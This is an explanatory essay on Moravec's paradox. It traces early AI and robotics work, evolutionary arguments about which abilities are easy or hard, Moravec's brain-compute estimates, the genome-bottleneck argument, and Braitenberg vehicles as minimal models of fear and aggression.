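# Moravec's paradox and what evolution made easy or hard: emotion, motor skill and intelligence

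## What the two claims say, and four meanings of "easy"

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning has been easier to give to machines than the perception and movement of a small child. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This looks like a paradox because most people would call checkers the harder task, since it takes thought and even a toddler can find the door.

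A second argument is based on animals instead of computers. Fear, anger and skilled movement are widespread among animals, but only one species has developed science and engineering. According to this argument, evolution therefore produced the first group easily and technological intelligence with difficulty. Movement counts as easy here but as hard in the first argument.

### Programs that reasoned and robots that could barely see

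Research on artificial intelligence began in the mid-1950s with tasks that educated adults find demanding. By 1965, as Moravec recounted in *The Universal Robot* (1991), computers could prove logical and geometrical theorems, solve calculus exercises and play checkers well. In their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also worked through how a program might solve the picture analogies in an IQ test. From this example they concluded that there was little merit in treating perception as separate from thought, a view that fits awkwardly with the paradox.

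From the mid-1960s, researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) explained that a good camera picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and that nothing in them marks where a teacup ends and the table begins. The first programs avoided this problem by looking only at bright blocks on a dark tabletop. They still located and grabbed a block only sometimes, even though they ran on more powerful computers than those that had handled chess and calculus.

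Shakey, a wheeled robot running at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, combined both kinds of program. Its planner, STRIPS, had a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and chained them into plans. Given the goal of pushing a block off a platform, it could produce a plan for the robot to find a ramp, push it against the platform, drive up and push the block off. The vision program needed about an hour to find the block and the ramp, even though the rooms contained only clean walls and a few large, smooth solids. The robot carried out the full task only in pieces.

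Shakey is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. According to Moravec, its creators cared about logic and left vision and motor control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, so those parts did not get the same effort as the reasoning.

The Stanford Cart addresses that worry because its builders prioritised perception and control from the start. Moravec wrote his doctoral thesis on it. In its obstacle-course program, the Cart moved one metre at a time, and the mainframe that steered it remotely took about 15 minutes to process the camera images before each move. A 20-metre trip across a large room or a loading dock took about five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. By 1984 a successor, Neptune, could cross a room in under an hour.

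The gap was still there in 1991. Carnegie Mellon then had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. Moravec reported that the only machine roboticists could offer for finding and moving the pieces on an ordinary board was complicated and unreliable.

### Newell's "myth", and three other versions

Allen Newell described the pattern before Moravec did. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he reported it as a belief already in circulation and called it a "myth". He was writing about the years 1955 to 1965, when research on machine intelligence split into two camps. One camp used networks and continuous quantities to recognise printed characters, speech and pictures. The other, which kept the name AI, wrote symbol-manipulating programs to work on games, theorems and puzzles. Recognition seemed intellectually shallow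 to the AI camp. In Newell's account, this split gave rise to the belief that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and the functions people share with animals were very difficult. On that view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence, and problem-solving was an "add-on".

Newell was explaining how a belief grew out of a division of labour. He gave no evidence in the passage that recognition was easy after all, so it is not a refutation. He was also not neutral, having co-written the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program. Later in the chapter he granted part of the point, acknowledging that the early programs managed chess, theorems and IQ analogies but not the "presumably trivial tasks" of common sense.

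The chapter also offers a better objection than calling the idea a "myth". Newell recalled that in the 1970s theorem provers turned out to handle only trivial tasks, and that real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. Machines had reasoned easily only about small problems that someone had already stated clearly.

Minsky came to the pattern by building things. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes a robot at MIT in the late 1960s that stacked children's blocks with a camera and a mechanical hand. Making it work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some checked by touch that a block was where the camera had placed it, and others checked that each planned step had happened. Even the rule against taking a block out of a tower to build the same tower higher, which no adult would think to state, became a problem. Minsky concluded that many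 everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that people miss this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If the most intricate processes run outside awareness, how effortless a task feels is almost no evidence of how much processing it requires.

In *Flesh and Machines*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (2002) blamed researchers' tastes. He wrote that early AI researchers took intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and left out what a child of four or five does without trying, such as finding the way from bedroom to living room. Brooks had already applied this view in the 1980s by setting out to build robots that only sensed and acted, with no reasoning layer.

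In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", and predicted which jobs were safe. The slogan is consistent only because the first adjective in each half describes difficulty for people and the second describes difficulty for machines.

Later restatements change the meaning further. Moravec's 1988 sentence compares a machine with an adult at one kind of task and with an infant at another. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes the paradox as a contrast between what people find difficult and what they find effortless. It says the paradox persists in a new form, in which AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software while the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help. *Intelligence Requires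 Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) adds socialising and recognising emotions to the list of things that are easy for people and demanding for computers. Neither is in Moravec's sentence, which refers to perception and mobility.

### The second claim, step by step

Set out in full, the argument from evolution has two premises about animals and one about what their distribution means.

1. Many kinds of animal show fear, anger and skilled movement.
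2. Only one species has built advanced technology.
3. What evolution produced many times was easy for it to produce, and what it produced once was hard.
4. So fear, anger and movement were easy for evolution, and technological intelligence was hard.

People who care about AI usually want to go one step further and infer that what evolution seldom reached will be hard to build, and what it reached often will be easy. This is the rarity argument. It needs separate support, because steps 1 to 4 could all be true even if engineers faced the reverse order of difficulty.

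Brooks considered, group by group, how far down the animal kingdom the first premise holds. A trapped mouse quivers, breathes hard and looks for a way out. A lizard startles and runs. A fish darts away from a snorkeller and seconds later seems as calm as before. Cockroaches flee footsteps but show no other sign of fear, and social insects attack creatures many times their size. Brooks thought nearly everyone would stop speaking of emotion at worms and amoebas.

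The mouse and the cockroach plainly share an affective response, a change in body and behaviour that something important to the animal sets off. It is less clear whether they share a feeling, the conscious experience that may go with the response. Brooks left open whether evolution added "real fear" only with the mammals. The everyday word "emotion" covers both responses and feelings. An essay in Nautilus notes that people now commonly think of emotions as consciously felt states, and that Darwin thought humans share some of these states of mind with other animals. The first premise is therefore open to dispute if it refers to feelings rather than responses.

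The second premise is hardly disputed. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) says that human-like intelligence evolved once and that no living species appears to be on the way to it. The third premise is the doubtful one. The same paper points out that whether a trait appears depends on how strongly selection favours it and on how much room there is for creatures that have it, so a trait can be rare because few animals would gain from it. A sample of one is also biased, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to look.

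### Four meanings

Both claims, then, depend on a word that can mean at least four things.

- *Easy for evolution*: natural selection reached the ability early, and in many separate lineages.
- *Cheap in neurons*: a small nervous system is enough for it.
- *Effortless*: a person does it without strain or attention.
- *Easy to build*: engineers can make a machine that does it.

Moravec's 1988 sentence is about what engineers can build, and the second claim is about evolution. Pinker's slogan makes sense only if it is read as being about both felt effort and engineering.

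Walking is easy in three of the four meanings but was hard in the fourth. Insects, lizards and dogs all walk, so it evolved early and often. It can also be done with few brain cells. Moravec estimated that the smartest insects have about a million, compared with a hundred billion in animals whose behaviour comes near that of humans. An adult can walk while thinking about something else. But walking was hard to build into robots. When Moravec sketched a general-purpose robot in 1991, he expected the first generation to roll on wheels because legs used too much power.

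Even those three do not always occur together. Walking takes a lot of effort for a one-year-old who is still learning, though the child has the same evolutionary history as an adult. Crossing a cluttered room also takes sight, which feels no harder than moving the legs, but Moravec estimated that vision with images requires a billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the cleverest insect has in total.

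Long division is nearly the reverse. Only humans do it, and only after schooling, and it is too recent for natural selection to have shaped anyone for it. It feels like work, and people are bad at long calculations. William Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but the digits after the 527th were wrong. A computer passed a billion digits in 1989, and nobody today would consider a machine that divides an achievement.

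It is less obvious how many neurons division needs. The only brains that do it are very large, but Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, noted that computers do arithmetic with as few gates (the elementary switches of a circuit) as possible, while human calculation is laborious. An animal may need a big brain to be able to learn division among a thousand other things, even though division itself needs almost no machinery. If so, an ability can need very little machinery and still be something evolution never produced.

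Chess is like long division here, because how hard a game feels depends largely on the player. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) states that playing chess far above human level is not computationally difficult, even though people cannot do it.

Researchers who try to measure the paradox have to choose among these meanings, and the choice can go unnoticed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which estimates how exposed American jobs are to automation, uses the spread of human performance as a proxy for evolutionary optimisation. Its reasoning is that people differ widely at tasks they find hard and little at tasks they find easy, because evolution has had longer to perfect the easy ones. This treats felt ease as a sign of evolutionary age. The index has three other components: how much training data exists, how much of the skill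 people can put into words, and how efficient the brain is at the task compared with a neural network. The first two could make a task hard to automate whatever its evolutionary history.

Moravec's claim went beyond what engineers had managed to build. In 1991 he wrote that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". To support this, he compared the human retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computations per second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the day. He also estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

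This estimate tries to take human feelings of effort out of the comparison, but it measures only how much computation a task takes to run. A task can need little computation and still be too hard for anyone to program, while one that needs a lot can become feasible as soon as hardware is fast enough. The estimate also assumes that a machine has to do roughly what the retina does.

### Movement in both piles

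The second claim treats skilled movement as easy, along with fear and anger, while Moravec treats it as hard. Read strictly, the two claims do not contradict each other, because the second is about evolution and Moravec's is about engineers.

The two claims conflict when someone uses the rarity argument to predict what machines will do. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. On the rarity argument, movement is a good candidate for early success in robotics, because something that evolved so often cannot be very difficult. Moravec concluded from the same history that movement is hard to copy, because selection has had so long to refine it.

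Fear and anger are harder to classify. In the *Emotion* section of his book, Minsky asked why so many people think emotion is harder to explain than intellect, and Moravec's 1984 essay suggests that a crude version of fear might take very little to build. He imagined sending a robot, Uranus, down a corridor to fetch a cup. It misses a door in poor light, miscounts the doors and heads for a stairwell. One routine keeps estimating the chance of a drop nearby. As the estimate rises, a second routine takes control from the cup-fetching program and backs the robot away. A bystander would say that the robot got scared and forgot its errand, and Moravec thought the bystander would be right. He compared the robot to an octopus distracted from a meal by hints of danger.

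Meanwhile Pluto, another of the laboratory's actual robots, barely moved, because its builders had not worked out how to coordinate three wheels that each steered and drove independently. A fear-like response therefore looked like a small addition to a control program, while rolling across the floor was an unsolved problem, although many animals both become frightened and move around. But the fear response was a thought experiment, and its two routines could be short only because they relied on sensors and vision programs for information about the ground. Vision had taken the Cart 15 minutes for each metre it travelled.

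## Why long-evolved skills might be hard to copy: the theoretical arguments

In 1991 Moravec began his explanation of the gap between reasoning and moving by pointing out that for hundreds of millions of years human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving to survive, whereas rational thinking of the kind used in chess was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. According to this long-optimisation argument, the skills that natural selection has refined for longest are the hardest for engineers to match.

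### How time could make a skill hard to copy

Suppose a fish hatches with slightly better motion detection than its siblings. It escapes a few more predators and passes the improvement on to more offspring, and later improvements build on that one. Such changes have had 5,000 times as long to accumulate in a skill that animals have needed for 500 million years, roughly the age of the vertebrates, as in one that is 100,000 years old. Moravec concluded that large parts of the brain had become efficiently organised for seeing and moving, and that the parts devoted to reasoning had not.

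People overlook their skill at seeing and moving partly because they use it without being aware of it, as Minsky observed, and partly because almost everyone has it. Moravec added that people had no competitors at reasoning until recently, so nothing showed them how poor they were at it.

A robot therefore has to match a nervous system that selection has refined for a very long time, and nobody can tell its programmer how that nervous system works. For chess or algebra, the standard is lower, and the rules are already in books.

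The second difficulty applies mostly to programs that people write by hand. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, gave the example of software that reads printed letters. In the late 1980s, programmers built the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS (million instructions per second), programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way, so nobody had to explain how people recognise an "a". Where there are enough examples to learn from, it therefore matters much less that a skill is unconscious, although the high standard remains.

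In the same paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem-proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. Growing computer power floods this landscape from the bottom up. He expected the peaks to be submerged within another half century, so his argument concerns the order in which machines catch up and does not imply that any skill is permanently out of reach.

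### From one retina to a whole brain

The landscape is only a metaphor unless someone can estimate how much computing power each height requires. Moravec had already tried to do this as a student at Stanford. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the computer his laboratory used.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million points. He assumed that the visual cortex was thick enough for a thousand layers of simple operations, such as sharpening edges, and that the eye processed ten images a second. The visual system would therefore perform 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 computer needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, which made the visual system 1.6 million times as fast (10,000 × 160). Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a computer might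 not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. A separate estimate, based on how often 40 billion neurons could switch between firing and not firing, put the whole brain at about a million PDP-10s.

Moravec compared AI research to early aviation. Flying is extremely difficult without a powerful enough engine, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have something in the air.

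The 1998 paper has a simpler calculation. It starts with Moravec's comparison of computer-vision programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales it up to the whole brain.

- The retina detects edges or motion at a million points, about ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
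- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is a weak check, since he had no independent evidence for Kasparov's efficiency and almost any fraction would have sounded plausible.

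Moravec's estimate also rose over time. A PDP-10 provided just under 1 MIPS, so his 1976 figure for the whole brain amounts to about a million MIPS. By 1991 his estimate was ten trillion operations a second, about ten times as much, and by 1998 it was ten times higher again. His predictions of when computers would match the brain changed too. In 1976 he thought a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in about ten years, and in 1998 he expected home computers to have it before 2030.

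Much of the uncertainty comes from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, which would lower the total to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. But when he counted signals between columns of cortical cells instead, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, because one large neuron can evolve as easily as two small ones, and that his figure could be too high or too low. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec scaled by weight, at about 50,000 MIPS per gram of brain, and called this "a risky extrapolation".

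Even a rough figure helps explain the paradox, though. A 1-MIPS computer far outdoes a person at arithmetic but has only a thousandth of one retina's computing power. According to Moravec, most AI researchers had to work with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. That was enough to follow a white line on a mottled background. Following a road took 100 MIPS, a coarse sense of three-dimensional space took 1,000, and finding objects in clutter took 10,000.

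Chess fits this pattern less well than its place in the foothills suggests. By Moravec's own figures, beating Kasparov took 300 times as much computing power as finding objects in clutter. Chess programs had that power because computer companies lent their best machines and built special chips for the publicity. So machines mastered chess first partly because people gave it more hardware.

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, doubted that computing power was what AI lacked. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times more. He also proposed a test. By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 should be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. If AI lacked only speed, someone should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw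 like a person, but very slowly.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) noted in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had followed computer speed. He said many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they expected speed to be the limit, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous stores of knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but he still thought computer power determined how fast AI progressed.

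Later work in vision supports Moravec more than McCarthy's test did. New Savanna (2026) quotes a vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed those structures. The researcher then discovered that Moravec had argued for raw computing power in 1976.

### A genome too small for a brain

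The hardware that Moravec was waiting for now exists. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second. The estimate assumes 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), each firing 1 to 100 times a second and doing about one multiplication and one addition per firing. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS equals 10^14 operations per second, the bottom of that range. A single H100, a processor widely used for AI, has similar power. Robots still do not move like animals, so a shortage of computing power cannot be the whole explanation.

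Erdil looked for the rest of the explanation in how much information evolution could pass on through the genome. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil put at 400 megabytes. That figure is too low. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes. Even that is more than 100,000 times too small to store the strengths of the brain's synapses.

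The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had reached the same conclusion in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) by calculating how much information it takes to list which neuron each synapse connects to. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so 10^14 synapses need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome can hold at most about a gigabyte, or 8 × 10^9 bits, which is too small by a factor of nearly half a million. A genome can specify every connection in a small nervous system, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

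Erdil argued that because of this mismatch, called the genome bottleneck, evolution could shape only the brain's general architecture, its learning procedure, and some basic instincts. It could not adjust each connection, as engineers do when they train a neural network. The brain then trains itself during life. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, that training takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

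Leading AI systems in 2024 already used more computation than that, and much more data. Erdil inferred that the brain must have better algorithms, or those systems would have been superhuman across the board. But the brain cannot be better at everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them. He expected the brain's advantage to lie in skills that meet two conditions:

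1. The skill is old, so selection has had time to work on it. Selection is slow: even when bacteria in a laboratory face antibiotics, resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread.
2. Being better at the skill substantially increases an animal's fitness, meaning roughly the number of descendants it leaves. Otherwise there is little pressure to improve, however much time passes.

Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning, in the form that separates people from chimpanzees, is too new.

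Erdil's version also explains why people misjudge difficulty. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Where selection has been strong for a long time, people end up at similar levels, and the skill looks easy because nobody is conspicuously good at it. (Erdil also proposed using this variation to forecast automation.)

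Zador accepted the same bottleneck but put much less weight on learning during life. Some animals show behaviours that they have had no time, or no suitable teacher, to learn from scratch. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Mice react defensively to a looming shape overhead, which may protect them from birds of prey. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

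Zador describes animal learning as two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which works over generations and stores its results as rules for wiring a brain. The inner loop is an individual's learning, which starts from the brain those rules produce. When an artificial network starts with random connections, its training has to accomplish what both loops do in animals. This is a more specific reason than Moravec's to expect movement to be hard, because a walking robot needs a substitute for both what a colt inherits and what it learns in its first hours.

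The colt also shows that a skill can be hard to produce even when the instructions for it are short. Its genome contains instructions for its whole body, so those it needs to walk within hours of birth fit in a fraction of a gigabyte. The hard part was finding them. Zador estimated that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals, and Moravec, in his exchange with Hanson, put an upper limit of about 10^18 on the number of survival experiments. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to study quantitatively how such a small genome can produce such elaborate circuits. If engineers can find equally compact rules for wiring a robot's controller, they would not need to repeat evolution's search each time they build one.

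### The same history, opposite forecasts

In the rarity argument, the same history leads to the opposite conclusion, that abilities which evolved repeatedly should be easy to build. Moravec himself reasoned this way in 1976. Intelligence had evolved separately in animals such as octopuses and birds, and he took this as a sign that it "need not be so difficult to construct".

The two arguments measure different stretches of time. The rarity argument is about how long evolution took to reach the first version of an ability, and the long-optimisation argument is about how long evolution has been improving it since. An ability that appeared early had a short first stretch and a long second one. That is why the forecasts come out nearly reversed when both arguments rank the same five abilities by how soon machines should acquire them:

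| Ability | Evolutionary history | Rarity argument | Long-optimisation argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear response | Old, in very many animals | Early | Late, since it is old and vital to survival |
| Walking | Old, in many lineages | Early | Late, for the same reason |
| Handling cloth | Grasping is old, but cloth is recent and human | Early if it counts as grasping, late if it counts as a human craft | Late, since it relies on old hand-eye coordination |
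| Fluent language | Recent, in one species | Late | Fairly early |
| Proving theorems | Very recent, in one species and only after training | Last | First |

The cloth row shows a weakness in the rarity argument. No other animal folds shirts, but primates grasp branches and fruit, and octopuses handle objects with eight flexible arms. Whether the ability counts as rare depends on how broadly it is described, and the argument includes no rule for choosing a description. The long-optimisation argument has a milder form of the same problem. Folding could be described as a recent skill, but it relies on eyes and hands that selection has been shaping for a very long time.

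Fear is an awkward case for the long-optimisation argument. A fear response is old and can determine whether an animal survives, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions. Yet the frightened robot Moravec imagined needed only two extra routines.

### Crude versions and best versions

The rarity argument may predict how soon engineers can build a crude version of a skill, while the long-optimisation argument may predict how long they will need to match its best form in animals. Zador's comparison of planes and birds shows how far apart these two achievements can be. A plane flies faster, higher and farther than any bird and carries much more, but it cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse.

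This works fairly well for the abilities that many animals share. Soon after the Second World War, researchers in cybernetics, which used simple circuits to imitate small nervous systems, built turtle-like robots that found their way to a lighted hutch to recharge. So a crude version of sensing and moving came early, before the theorem-proving programs. The frightened robot also fits, since its two routines crudely imitate how a mouse tells a hawk's shadow from a cloud's and runs from the hawk.

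The reconciliation fails for abilities that only humans have. If an ability's rarity showed that it was hard to build, even a crude theorem prover should have come late. But computers were proving theorems by 1965, when robots could not yet cross a cluttered room. Those programs were limited, but they were no cruder than the turtles.

One of McCarthy's comments on the 1976 essay suggests why: "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." He meant it as a warning against copying neural networks simply because animals have them, but it applies here too. Evolution can reach mathematics only through a long series of animals, each of which has to survive and reproduce with the brain it has. A programmer can start with the rules of logic and ignore everything else an animal needs. An ability may therefore be rare in nature because evolution had no path to it, and someone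 who can design the ability directly doesn't need one.

So the distinction between crude and best versions supports only half of the rarity argument. Simple machinery can probably achieve a crude version of an ability that evolved many times, but we can infer little about how hard an ability is to build from the fact that it evolved once.

### Where the explanation could fail

Erdil raised a counterexample to the long-optimisation argument: basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than any animal. He answered that communication did not meet the second condition. An animal that communicates well gains little if the others around it communicate badly, so selection for the skill was weak until human culture took off.

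That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Biologists can estimate a skill's age from fossils and living relatives, but Erdil offers no independent measure of how valuable it was. If an old skill turns out to be easy to copy, anyone can explain it away by saying it was never very valuable. A simpler reply is that computers surpass animals in the quantity of data they transmit, just as planes surpass birds in speed, but sending data between two machines does not require judging from a stranger's posture whether the stranger is about to attack.

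A skill's age may also not show how much evolution optimised it. If evolution found the best possible design for walking within 50 million years, the next 300 million added nothing. Erdil acknowledged this possibility, but took the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as a sign, though not a decisive one, that longer optimisation leads to much better designs. As a defence of the paradox, this reasoning is nearly circular, because the argument is supposed to explain that poor performance.

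Moravec's 1976 essay offers better support. He argued that searching for the best arrangement of parts takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution avoids this by building in stages, from molecules to cells to organs, which is much faster but generally gives a less efficient result than the best possible design. He presumed that something equivalent to a human being could be vastly smaller and more efficient, and that evolution on Earth had lacked the time and space to produce it. If so, evolution still has improvements to make.

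Evolution could still have got stuck. Zador noted that the basic organisation of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain from which much of human intelligence seems to derive, was in place about 100 million years ago. He also saw no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. Perhaps the basic design stopped improving long ago and later changes were mostly adjustments. That would weaken the link between a skill's age and its difficulty, but the skill might be no easier to match, because a design that peaked early would still be at its peak.

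The most serious objection is that reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec came close to saying so in *Mind Children*, in a passage that Zador quotes. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and wrote that it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If that is true, nobody can build reasoning before building that knowledge. The early programs that seemed to show otherwise, such as Shakey's planner, lacked the common sense that reasoning needs outside small, fully specified worlds.

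Moravec knew this, and in 1991 he complained that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He guessed that the parts of rational thought AI had imitated were "only about one millionth of the problem". He planned to build robots with the abilities of increasingly complex animals and to add full reasoning between 2030 and 2040, once the robots could simulate the world around them.

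Others thought reasoning did not need a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed that programs could instead learn to act in software environments such as operating systems and databases. Zador, however, expected in 2019 that AI would need the foundation first, and suggested aiming for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away.

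Events did not follow that order. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, whose first author is Zador, reports that language models now solve open problems in mathematics, while no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also notes that the human brain's language network is anatomically separable from the systems for other kinds of thinking. Evidently, a machine can reason well beyond small, closed worlds without first being able to move like a mouse.

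But language models may have received the older knowledge indirectly. A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", as *NeuroAI and Beyond* points out, whereas a model learns the word from the words that appear around it in text. The people who wrote that text had already put some of their physical experience into words. Machines do not need this help to learn games. AlphaZero, for example, learned by interacting with a virtual environment rather than from a fixed collection of examples. When models reason about illnesses or heavy boxes, they rely on what people have written about these things, so their success does not show that such reasoning could have developed without sensorimotor experience somewhere in its history.

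## How little machinery fear and anger need: evidence from models and animal brains

Moravec never built the frightened robot he described in 1984. That same year, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about even simpler machines. Braitenberg's vehicles consist only of sensors, motors and the wires between them, with no program. Yet someone watching two of them would probably say that one was afraid of lamps and the other was angry at them.

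### Two sensors and two motors

Both vehicles are carts with a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side at the back. The closer a sensor is to a lamp, the stronger its signal, and a stronger signal makes a motor turn its wheel faster. In Vehicle 2a, a wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side. Vehicle 2b has the same parts, but its wires cross. As the University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains, the wiring determines which wheel turns faster, and so which way the cart veers.

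Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, and each unit of signal adds 1 centimetre per second to a wheel's speed. A lamp is ahead and to the right, so the right sensor gives a signal of 8 and the left sensor gives 4.

- *Straight wires (2a)*: The right wheel moves at 8 cm/s and the left at 4. The cart goes forward at the average, 6 cm/s, and turns left, away from the lamp, at (8 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees. Once it is far enough away for the signals to drop to 2 and 1, it slows to 1.5 cm/s.
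- *Crossed wires (2b)*: The left wheel moves at 8 cm/s and the right at 4, so the cart turns towards the lamp just as quickly. When it faces the lamp, the two signals are equal, and they grow as it approaches. By the time they reach 20, the cart is moving at 20 cm/s, and it runs into the lamp.

In passages quoted in teaching notes from the University of Sussex, Braitenberg called 2a a coward and wrote that 2b hits its targets "as if it wanted to destroy them". He also wrote that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". He used the word love for a cart whose straight wires slow the motors down instead of speeding them up, so that it comes to rest facing the lamp.

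This is a very crude kind of fear. A coward with a lamp directly ahead gets equal signals from both sides and may drive straight into the lamp. But real robots of about this complexity can look frightened. Evans, in *Can robots have emotions*, described shoe-sized robots in his laboratory at the University of the West of England that stopped dead at an obstacle, turned around and hurried away. He could not resist the impression that they were afraid of collisions.

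Braitenberg explained such impressions with what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easier to invent a machine that behaves a certain way than to work out a machine's mechanism by watching it, and people who try to work out the mechanism usually imagine one that is too complicated.

Minsky thought people make a related mistake when they compare emotion with intellect. He argued in *Emotion* that people attribute an outstanding achievement to passion or inspiration, which they can see, and overlook the thinking that produced it. Emotion then seems more mysterious than reason partly because people credit it with what reason did. In Minsky's example, a sleepy person keeps working by imagining a rival, Professor Challenger. He described the resulting anger as a tool for staying awake, no less rational than using a stick to reach something.

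In Minsky's account, only infant emotions are simple, and he had no experiment to show how simple. He believed that emotions begin in infancy as nearly separate brain-machines, which later come to make use of one another, so adult emotions are closely tied to thought. He also suspected that intelligent machines would need emotions, because any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with other goals and need some defence against them.

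### What separates an emotion from a reflex

A cart that steers away from a lamp may have no more emotion than a knee that jerks when a doctor taps it. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, proposed a way to tell emotions from reflexes without first settling what an animal feels. They defined an emotion as an internal state of the brain that certain stimuli trigger and that causes behaviour. Such a state should have four properties:

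- *Scalability*: It comes in degrees. Darwin noted that a startled horse may do anything from glancing at an object to leaping violently aside.
- *Valence*: It is positive or negative, and opposite states tend to produce opposite behaviour, such as approach and withdrawal.
- *Persistence*: It outlasts whatever set it off. After a threat, heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes.
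- *Generalisation*: Many different stimuli can trigger it, and it affects behaviour in other situations. Honeybees that experimenters had shaken hard later reacted more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

Braitenberg's coward has the first property, since it moves faster near the lamp, and arguably the second, since it does the opposite of the aggressive cart. It lacks the other two, because when someone switches off the lamp, its signals drop to zero and it stops at once, retaining nothing that could affect what it does next.

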